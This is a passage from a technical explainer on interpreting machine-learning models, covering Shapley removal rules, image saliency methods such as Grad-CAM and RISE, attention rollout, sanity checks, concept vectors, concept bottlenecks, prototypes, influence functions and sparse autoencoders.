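Words can likewise be grouped into phrases, and time-series measurements into windows. The words "New" and "York" mean little separately, and one heartbeat in an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, spans many measurements. Table columns can also need grouping. Covert and colleagues warn that removing correlated columns one at a time can hide their importance, as with the alarm that either of two sensors can set off.

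Grouping adds an assumption because a person or an algorithm has to choose the boundaries. If a region contains a dog's ear and some grass, its single score doesn't show which of the two mattered. Very small groups bring back the problem that neighbours can supply the information that was removed.

Some methods group the scores instead of the inputs. XRAI scores each pixel with Integrated Gradients, adds up the scores within each region and divides by the region's area. Without the division, a large stretch of sky could outrank a small face just because it is larger.

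### Marginal and conditional removal

When a method samples replacement values, it can draw them from all rows or only from rows that resemble the input. A very small model shows how much depends on this. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

and suppose that x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁. Both features have mean 0, and the input is (1, 1). The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so there is one point to divide.

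Marginal removal draws the missing values from the whole dataset, whatever the remaining features are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here x_S stands for the features that are present, X_rest for random values of the others, and E for the average. Conditional removal draws only from cases that match the features that are present:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

| Features present | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
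|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when x₂ is present alone. Marginal removal then fills in x₁ from all rows, where its average is 0. Conditional removal uses only rows with x₂ = 1, where x₁ is always 1. With marginal removal, x₁ adds the whole point whether it comes first or second, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). With conditional removal, whichever feature comes first adds the whole point, so the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2).

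Weaker correlations have a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues examine f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Marginal removal gives scores of (1, 2, 3) whatever the correlation. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ and x₁ is independent of both, conditional removal gives (1, 2 + ρ/2, 3 − ρ/2). The scores of x₂ and x₃ move closer as the correlation grows, and both equal 2.5 when ρ = 1.

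### True to the model or true to the data?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for marginal removal in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, using a binary version of the copied feature. They consider it wrong to give x₂ half the credit when the function never uses it.

A causal argument for marginal removal starts from the difference between a real property, such as an applicant's income, and the number entered into the algorithm. Anyone can change the number in the income field without changing the other fields. To learn how the field affects the output, one should therefore set it and let the other fields vary as they normally do, as marginal removal does. This requires no theory of how income affects anything else in the world.

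Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal and used marginal removal as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal removal is the right definition, and that efforts to approximate conditional removal more closely were therefore a mistake.

Covert and colleagues, who include both inventors of SHAP, argue for conditional removal. They interpret v(S) as a prediction by someone who knows only the features in S, and prove that conditional removal is the only rule consistent with both the laws of probability and the data distribution. Someone who knows only that x₂ = 1 should predict 1, since x₁ must also be 1. Marginal removal gives 0 because it doesn't account for the dependence between x₁ and x₂.

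Both arguments are sound, but they concern different questions. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal removal when the explanation should be "true to the model" and conditional removal when it should be "true to the data". They test each method in a setting that suits it.

One experiment used a logistic regression trained on loan records to predict default. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value, and up to ten of them were set to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the marginal score in a linear model is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ its average. Setting the feature to its average removes exactly that amount from the model's linear output, so the marginal ranking was almost certain to do better.

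They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. With this model, conditional removal recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal removal. But marginal removal did about as well after they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. The conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while the elastic net took seconds, so a biologist may do better to change the model than the removal rule.

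Credit for an unused feature can still be informative. Chen and colleagues trained a model on health-survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model never received body mass index, but conditional removal gave it some importance because it correlates with the features the model did receive. The same technique could reveal that a lending model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute its developers left out, although an ordinary correlation analysis could reveal this too.

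*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third rule, based on real-world causal relationships between features. In the copied-feature example, if x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ does not change x₁, and the result is (1, 0). If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ does change x₁, and the result is (1/2, 1/2). This settles the question for anyone who knows which feature causes which, but most users of a table with 46 columns don't know that.

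To explain a decision by one model, such as a refused loan, marginal removal is the better starting point because it gives no credit to columns that the model ignores. It is also what most users get. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP use marginal removal by default, while the shapr package offers many ways to estimate the conditional version. Marginal and conditional removal both need only the model's outputs and a sample of data.

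The choice of removal rule may make little difference to the people who read the scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in what "absent" means. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, no version improved performance over showing no explanation, but explanations made participants more confident. This is a reason not to expect better decisions from a better removal rule alone, though it doesn't show which version describes a model correctly.

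### Inputs the model has never seen

Marginal removal has a serious drawback. In the copied-feature example it evaluates the model on rows such as (1, −0.7), which cannot occur. For f = x₁ this does no harm, but consider another model:

g(x₁, x₂) = 11x₁ − 10x₂

In every row of the data, x₁ equals x₂, so f and g make identical predictions there. At (1, 1), however, marginal removal gives attributions of (1, 0) for f and (11, −10) for g, while conditional removal gives (1/2, 1/2) for both.

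A supporter of marginal removal can reply that g does use x₂, and that a typing error in x₂ would change the output by ten times the error. A software tester would want to know this. But real cases with a higher x₂ do not get lower predictions, even though the −10 might suggest that they do.

Rows like (1, −0.7), photographs with grey squares and sentences with missing words are all off-distribution inputs. A model can behave differently on such inputs than on real ones, so explanations that rely on them can be misleading. Integrated Gradients has the same problem, because the straight line from a black image to a photograph passes through images unlike those in the training data.

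One remedy is to replace the removed input with realistic values. Inpainting does this for images and conditional removal does it for tables, but the conditional averages are hard to estimate. A table with many continuous columns may have no rows that match the remaining features, which leaves nothing to average.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) compares several alternatives. Some assume a distribution for the data and sample from it. These methods were the most accurate on simulated data that followed the normal distribution they assumed, but became notably less accurate on data that did not.

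Regression avoids sampling by training a second model to predict f(x) from the features in S alone. If that model is trained to minimise squared error, its ideal prediction is the conditional average. However, each subset needs its own regression, and eight features have 254 subsets besides the empty and full ones. Olsen and Christensen use TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, which can make predictions for a new table without further training. TabPFN was the most accurate method in most of their tests and marginally worse than the best method in the rest.

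Realistic replacements have their own drawbacks. The explanation depends on a second model, whose errors become errors in the scores. A good replacement also restores whatever the rest of the input reveals about the missing part, as with the dog's head.

The other remedy is to train the model to handle missing features. A developer who controls the training can set random features to zero, so that the model learns to treat a zero as a missing value. Covert and colleagues prove that if the model learns this task perfectly, and the choice of features to hide does not depend on the input, then setting a feature to zero is equivalent to conditional removal. If the model is already trained, the developer can instead train a surrogate to reproduce its outputs from inputs with hidden features. This requires only the original model's outputs, but the scores then partly describe the surrogate rather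 than the original model.

Madsen and colleagues apply the same idea to text. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learned to restore passages in which a mask token had replaced a random share of the words, from none to all. The mask token therefore came to mean "no information at this position", and they use it as the baseline for Integrated Gradients.

Integrated Gradients computes gradients at points along a path from the mask token to the actual word. The model was trained only on the two ends of this path, because each position in training held either the mask token or a word, never a blend of the two. Occlusion with the mask token avoids this problem because it uses only the two ends.

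## How do you find the parts of an image a classifier relied on?

Integrated Gradients, LIME and occlusion all work on images, but gradients tend to give speckled heatmaps that are hard to read, and methods that hide parts of the picture have to run the classifier many times. Some of the methods below use the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together and that many networks keep a coarse map of the picture in their inner layers. Others trace information through transformers, a type of network that handles both text and images.

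### Smoothing a noisy gradient

Each pixel has three gradients, one per colour. The usual heatmap shows the largest of them, ignoring the sign. It often looks like static, with bright specks far from any object.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest a reason. They followed the gradient along a short line from a photograph to a copy that looks identical to a person. The classifier was right at every point on the line, but the gradient for a single pixel swung sharply. Its value at the photograph itself is therefore partly an accident. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image n times and average the gradient maps:

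φ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

where εₖ is the noise in copy k. They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and that more than 50 copies made little visible difference. SmoothGrad needs gradients, and Captum implements it. A variant called VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye, and they admit that the specks might mark scattered pixels the network does rely on. If so, smoothing makes the heatmap look more plausible but reflect the network less faithfully.

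### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly one pattern appears at each place. Later layers have coarser grids but respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of objects. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build a heatmap from the last of these layers:

1. Run the network and keep the last layer's feature maps, A¹ to Aᴷ.
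2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every number in these maps.
3. Average the gradients over each map. The average, αₖ, estimates how much map k raises the class score.
4. Multiply each map by its αₖ, add them up, and set negative totals to zero.
5. Stretch the result to the size of the image.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose one map responds to whiskers and has a 4 in its top-left cell, another responds to floppy ears and has a 2 in its bottom-right cell, and their averages for "cat" are 0.5 and −0.25. The heatmap's top-left cell gets 4 × 0.5 = 2, and its bottom-right cell gets 2 × −0.25 = −0.5, which step 4 turns into zero. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because they want only the regions that support the class. As a result, the heatmap can't show which regions counted against the class.

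The last layer often has a 7×7 grid, so each cell covers 32×32 pixels of a 224×224 image. Stretching the grid to the size of the image blurs the edges of the cells but adds no detail. To recover detail, Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the heatmap by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass.

Grad-CAM needs gradients and internal activations, and it assumes that each cell of the grid still represents the same place in the image. The library pytorch-grad-cam implements it. The method suits networks such as ResNet-50 particularly well, because they average each final map and pass the averages to a single linear layer. In these networks, αₖ is proportional to the network's own weight for map k, and the heatmap before step 4 adds up to the class score, apart from a constant. In other networks, αₖ is only an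 approximation.

### Random masks

RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, needs only the model's outputs. It covers the image with thousands of random masks, runs the classifier on each masked copy, and scores a pixel by the average output over the copies in which that pixel stayed visible:

φ(p) ≈ [1 / (N · E[M])] · Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(p)

Here p is a pixel, N is the number of masks, Mᵢ(p) is 1 if mask i leaves p unchanged and 0 if it blackens p, ⊙ multiplies the image and mask pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the average mask value.

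RISE makes each mask by smoothly enlarging a small grid of random zeros and ones and shifting it by a random amount. Masking every pixel separately would allow 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ different masks for a 224 by 224 image, and scattered changes to single pixels can alter a classifier's output for reasons that have little to do with the picture's content. A pixel that makes no difference to the output gets a score equal to the average output over all masks, not zero, so only the differences between pixels within a RISE heatmap are informative.

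In one photograph of a flock of sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

### Following attention through a transformer

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers. The standard version, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches and treats each one as a token. An extra "class token" collects information from the patches, layer by layer, and the network uses that token to make its prediction. Attention weights determine how much each token takes from every other token in each layer.

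It is tempting to use the class token's attention weights in the last layer as a heatmap. By then, though, every token is a mixture of many others. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the input. Each layer adds what a token gathers to what it already held, so rollout counts the two equally:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

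where W holds the layer's attention weights, averaged over its parallel attention heads, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying these matrices through all the layers gives the share of each patch in the final class token. If the class token attends only to patch 1 in both layers of a two-layer network, and patch 1 attends only to itself, the patch's share is 1/2 after the first layer and 3/4 after the second.

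Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text, with a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured the effect on the prediction. The last layer's raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, while rollout reached 0.71.

Rollout needs only the attention weights, so it ignores the rest of the network and produces the same heatmap for every class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, it gives the same explanation for "cat" as for "dog". *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) compared four methods by removing patches from the most to the least important, and then in reverse order. If a method ranks the patches well, the prediction collapses quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. On ImageNet photographs, the gap between the two curves was 0.27 for rollout and between 0.34 and 0.38 for the other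 three methods, which include the paper's own.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, took a different route and extended relevance propagation to attention layers. Attention multiplies activations by each other and also uses a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. The older LRP rules suit neither operation. AttnLRP adds these:

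- For a product, each factor gets half of the relevance.
- For a softmax, input i gets xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ), where sᵢ is the softmax's i-th output and Rᵢ is the relevance that arrived there.
- For a layer that rescales activations to a standard size, relevance passes through unchanged.

In the earlier example, 2x₁ + x₁x₂ at (1, 3), the product rule splits the three points from x₁x₂ equally between the two inputs. This gives (3.5, 1.5), the same as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

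The softmax rule doesn't preserve the total relevance. A softmax with N inputs returns 1/N for each of them even when they are all zero, so part of its output doesn't come from any input. AttnLRP leaves that part unassigned. Most earlier methods assigned it to the inputs, which could make the scores numerically unstable. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that relevance was also lost because LRP methods for transformers had ignored positional encoding, the numbers that mark where each token sits.

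The LXT library implements AttnLRP, which needs the network's weights and activations. For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues add another LRP rule that reduces noise.

| Method | Access | What it assumes about the network |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | The gradient is informative once averaged over similar images |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and internal activations | Each cell in a late layer still represents one place in the image |
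| RISE | Outputs only | The outputs still make sense when parts of the image are black |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | Softmax attention between all patches, and a class token |
| AttnLRP | Weights and internal activations | Every kind of layer has a propagation rule |

Recent image transformers break several of these assumptions. Swin restricts attention to small windows, and EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a linear formula that needs less computation. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found in *HiLRP* that when AttnLRP runs on such networks without suitable rules, the relevance can shrink to exactly zero in the deep layers or grow several times over. The heatmaps don't reveal the problem, because some pixels are still brighter than others even when the total relevance is zero. Their method sorts the operations in these networks into four types and applies one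 rule to each type.

### The sanity checks of 2018

A method that barely depends on the model can also produce a good-looking heatmap. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this in two ways.

The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down. This destroys what the network has learned, so its explanations should change. The second test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

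The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps stayed the same no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced strikingly similar pictures.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had lost their trained weights, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the outline can appear in the heatmap whatever the gradients are. A user who looks only at absolute values could easily mistake such a heatmap for a real explanation.

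Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome depends on the task. In a dataset of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture, so a random network may respond to it, and the correct heatmap for a trained network would highlight it too. We then can't judge the method by the similarity of the two heatmaps.

They therefore built tasks in which the correct heatmap should differ from a random network's. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, a network received two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in both tasks, and its heatmaps looked clearly different from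 those of a random network.

This shows that Guided Backpropagation depends on the model to some extent, although the evidence is mostly example heatmaps. The method still isn't a safe choice for ordinary photographs, because a heatmap that would look the same for a broken network does little to show whether the network is broken. Passing the checks is also a weak reason to use a method, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still be wrong.

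### Do results carry over to other networks?

Most of the early evidence about these methods came from convolutional networks. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 methods on ResNet-50, which is convolutional, and on seven transformers or hybrids. They tested every network on the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact outlines of the objects. Attention rollout and AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16, because the other transformers have no class token and AttnLRP had no rules for their kinds of attention.

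One measure was the pointing game, in which the score is the share of heatmaps whose brightest pixel lies inside a rectangle drawn around the object. The objects are large and mostly central, so choosing points at random would score about 0.61.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
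| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.64 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | – |

Grad-CAM has the best score in the first three columns but does worse than a random point in the last. EfficientViT-B2 has a 7×7 grid in its final layer, but its linear attention mixes information from the whole image into every cell, so a cell no longer represents one place. Consistent with this, Nishankar and colleagues found that activity was spread much more evenly across the grid than in Swin-B. The later *HiLRP* paper, by most of the same researchers, instead attributes the low score to the lack of a spatial feature map. The earlier explanation is more convincing because the team checked that the grid exists.

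The ranking of explanation methods on one network only weakly predicts their ranking on another. Across all pairs of networks, the average rank correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17, so a method's success on ResNet-50 is poor evidence that it will work on a newer network.

The rectangles also make some of the methods look more accurate than they are. Nishankar and colleagues therefore give more weight to the share of the total attribution that falls inside the object's exact outline, a stricter measure that they computed for six gradient and Grad-CAM-type methods. A random map would put 18% there, and no tested method put more than 60%. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM's score fell from perfect with the rectangles to 51% with the outlines. On EfficientViT-B2 it scored 27%, compared with 57% for VarGrad,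 which equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Part of Grad-CAM's loss is inevitable, since cells of 32×32 pixels can't follow an outline.

Stability varied just as much. On ResNet-50, slight changes to the images barely affected the heatmaps from Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, but on ViT-B/16 the method's average instability was about 90 times higher. Its formula divides by a quantity that can come close to zero when every patch attends to every other, and a few extreme images dominate the average. Attention rollout's heatmaps were the most stable on ViT-B/16, but they were nearly flat and so hardly responded to any change in the image.

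The simpler methods were faster. Grad-CAM took 27 milliseconds per image, AttnLRP 57, RISE 670 and occlusion 11,000. SmoothGrad supposedly took less time than a single plain gradient, even though it averages several, so small timing differences between the fast methods are probably not meaningful.

The benchmark's networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so size may explain some of the differences between designs. For example, Grad-CAM scored 0.70 on EfficientViT-B1 and 0.55 on the larger B2. The methods that involve chance ran with a single random seed. Grad-CAM's results can also depend on the chosen layer and the software. When the team repeated the stability test with a new implementation and a different set-up, Grad-CAM's instability on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27. The finding that rankings change between networks is more reliable than any single number.

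### Why covering the object is not enough

Neither the pointing game nor the exact outlines measure faithfulness. A faithful heatmap can score badly on them, as it can against recordings of where people looked. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a classifier uses the road to recognise a car, and the pointing game counts a heatmap that highlights the road as a miss. An unfaithful heatmap can also score well. The HiLRP team found that a fixed blob in the centre of the picture, independent of both image and model, gets a near-perfect pointing score on datasets of large, central objects. This makes the pointing score of 0.97 that the same paper reports for its own method on EfficientViT less impressive.

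Grad-CAM's low score on EfficientViT-B2 probably means that the Grad-CAM heatmaps are wrong, not that the network relies on the background. In the occlusion heatmaps, the patch that mattered most was on or near the object for 88% of the images.

The benchmark included a direct test of faithfulness, which changed small random sets of input values and checked whether the output changed more when the heatmap rated those values as important. The correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.09, and the differences between methods were no larger than chance would produce. Each set contained only 224 values, less than half a percent of the image, so the outputs may have hardly changed. The benchmark therefore provides a lot of evidence about where heatmaps fall but very little about whether they are faithful.

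In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) tested explanation methods on segmentation networks, which label every pixel. They covered the 20% of pixels within an object that a method rated highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. A method that hides square regions one at a time did best, but it had an advantage because it measures almost the same thing as the test. A gradient method was faster and more stable under small changes to the image. The comparison still revealed differences that the researchers could not have seen by looking at the heatmaps.

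## Can a model be explained through concepts or examples?

A heatmap can show that a classifier relied on a zebra's flank, but not whether the stripes, the colour or the outline mattered. Some properties, like a sepia tint, have no specific location, so LIME cannot explain predictions based on them by selecting patches of the image. Other methods therefore explain a model through concepts or examples from its training data.

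### Testing for a concept

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measures whether a concept such as "striped" tends to raise the score of a class such as "zebra":

1. Collect some examples of the concept, say 30 photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations of one layer.
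3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.
4. For each zebra photograph, compute how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move in the direction of v.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which this rate is positive.

The rate in step 4 is a directional derivative:

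S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the layer's activations for photograph x, and h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the class score. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

TCAV, which Captum implements, needs activations, gradients and examples of the concept, but no retraining. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's labels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses TCAV to examine whether the concept "woman" affects how strongly a classifier predicts "doctor".

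Any set of photographs, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. The repetition matters because the vector depends on which random photographs the classifier received, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out.

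Step 5 counts only signs, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the scores of weak concepts unstable. If a concept has no effect, the estimate of S falls just above or below zero by chance. More example photographs bring the estimate closer to zero but leave its sign random. In a layer that feeds directly into the class score, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so a neutral concept can score 1 in one run and 0 in the next. The paper instead replaces each yes-or-no count with Φ(αS), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 when S is zero.

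A smoother vote doesn't help if the concept vector represents the wrong thing. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify skin lesions, then added a microscope lens to some of the test images, mostly those of melanoma. The network had never seen the lens in training, so it could not have learned to rely on it, but concept vectors still gave the lens considerable importance. In the test images, a direction that separates pictures with the lens from those without it also partly separates melanomas from other lesions.

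Their own method, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the lens. In networks that had trained on melanomas with the lens, its share of the final scores rose to as much as 43%. ICON also reports the variation that none of the concepts explains, which can reveal that the list of concepts is incomplete. But when two concepts overlap, it assigns the shared variation to the stronger one, which could be the wrong one.

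### Concepts built into the model

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid searching for concepts afterwards by making the network predict them first. One part of the network, g, turns the input into concept values, and a second part, f, predicts the label from those values alone:

ŷ = f(g(x))

For knee x-rays, g predicts ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and f turns them into a grade of arthritis from 0 to 3. The developer can train the two parts separately or minimise a combined error:

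label error + λ · (sum of the concept errors)

where λ determines how much the concepts count. This approach requires control of training and concept labels for the training images. PyC, a PyTorch library, implements it.

The bottleneck model was about as accurate as an ordinary network. On x-rays, its typical error was 0.42, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the jointly trained version misclassified 20% and the ordinary network 17.5%. When Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that the background no longer matched the species as it had in training, the bottleneck model misclassified 48% and the ordinary network 63%.

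People can also correct the concepts by hand. If the network reads a smudge as a bone spur, a radiologist can change the bone spur value, and f produces a new grade. Correcting two concepts on each x-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The experiment simulated these corrections using recorded readings, mostly from a single radiologist, so it doesn't show how well a radiologist would work with the system.

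Correcting concepts can also make predictions worse. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The value labeled "bone spur" no longer reliably measured bone spurs, and f had adapted to whatever it now represented.

This is related to a wider problem called information leakage. A concept value is usually a score such as 0.71 rather than a yes or no, so it can carry extra information about the label, which f learns to use. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) show how severe leakage can be by replacing the concepts in an existing bottleneck method for bird species with random words. The method still came close to the accuracy of an unrestricted network, using only one or two of these words per prediction.

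The method had labelled each concept only on images of the species it was assigned to, so learning the concept was almost the same as learning the species. When De Santis and colleagues labelled every concept on all the images, accuracy fell sharply. Real concepts then did slightly better than random words, as long as each prediction used only a few concepts. Limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a bottleneck's concepts mean what their names suggest.

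### Prototypes

A network can also compare the input with parts of training images. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*, in 2019. It learns several prototypes for each class, such as the head of one particular clay-coloured sparrow. For a new photograph, it measures the squared distance d² between each prototype and the activations at every position in the image, and converts the smallest distance into a similarity:

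similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The class score is a weighted sum of these similarities. During training, the method repeatedly replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so that there is always a real picture to show.

ProtoPNet requires control over the model's training, but the training data needs only ordinary class labels. On bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same networks without prototypes. The open-source library CaBRNet implements it.

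The explanation "this looks like that" is accurate in that the similarities determine the score. But the network measures similarity between activations, and people may not see what the two patches have in common. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in 2021 that changes people barely notice, such as compression artefacts, can alter the similarities considerably. A user who sees two bird heads side by side may assume that the beak matters when the network is responding to something else.

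### Influential training examples

Influence functions give a score to each training example instead of each input feature. They estimate how the output for x would change if the developer removed one example, z, and trained the model again. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, who later worked on concept bottlenecks, brought this old statistical technique to modern machine learning in 2017. The estimated change is

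Δf(x) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where n is the number of training examples, L(z) is the model's error on z, and both gradients are with respect to the model's weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. It describes how quickly that error grows as the weights move away from their trained values.

A model that always predicts the average of its training data predicts 4 when trained on the values 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the error is half the squared difference, H is 1, the gradient for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the estimated effect of removing that value is −6/4 = −1.5. Retraining without it lowers the prediction by 2, from 4 to 2. The estimate is too small because it treats the removal as a tiny change. This discrepancy almost disappears with thousands of examples.

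The method needs the model's weights, its gradients and the original training data, but no new labels or retraining. Captum implements it. For a large network, H is too big to compute, so the software approximates it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a clear minimum of the error, which is often untrue of deep networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi found in 2020 that the estimates for such networks often agreed poorly with the results of retraining.

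In 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic applied approximate influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect a model's output, to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The most influential passages often just shared words with the prompt in smaller models, but tended to share its theme in larger ones. A list of such passages can suggest where a behaviour came from, but it doesn't show which part of each passage mattered.

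### Sparse autoencoders

TCAV and the original concept bottlenecks work only with concepts that somebody thought of in advance, which rules out concepts people don't yet have. De Santis and colleagues mention examples from chess, which researchers extracted from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead looks for concepts in the model's activations, without any labels.

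Interpreting single neurons rarely works because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction rather than its own neuron. Two neurons can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present at a time, the direction of the two activations identifies it, but neither activation does so alone.

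An SAE tries to recover such directions. It turns the activations x into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a unit, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most units at zero. Newer designs, such as TopK, drop the second term and keep only the k largest units. Many papers call the units "features", though they are parts of the SAE, not of the model's input.

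A typical sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, turns the 2,304 activations at one layer into 73,728 units, with around 160 active at a time. An SAE needs access to the model's activations and must be trained on a large supply of inputs, but the model stays unchanged. SAELens is a library for working with SAEs on language models, and Prisma is one for vision models.

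The units come without names, so researchers usually ask a language model to supply them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, show GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages that strongly activate a unit and ask for a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then receives the description and 100 other passages, half of which activate the unit, and guesses which ones do. Its accuracy is the unit's interpretability score. (Natural language autoencoders skip the units and turn activations directly into text.)

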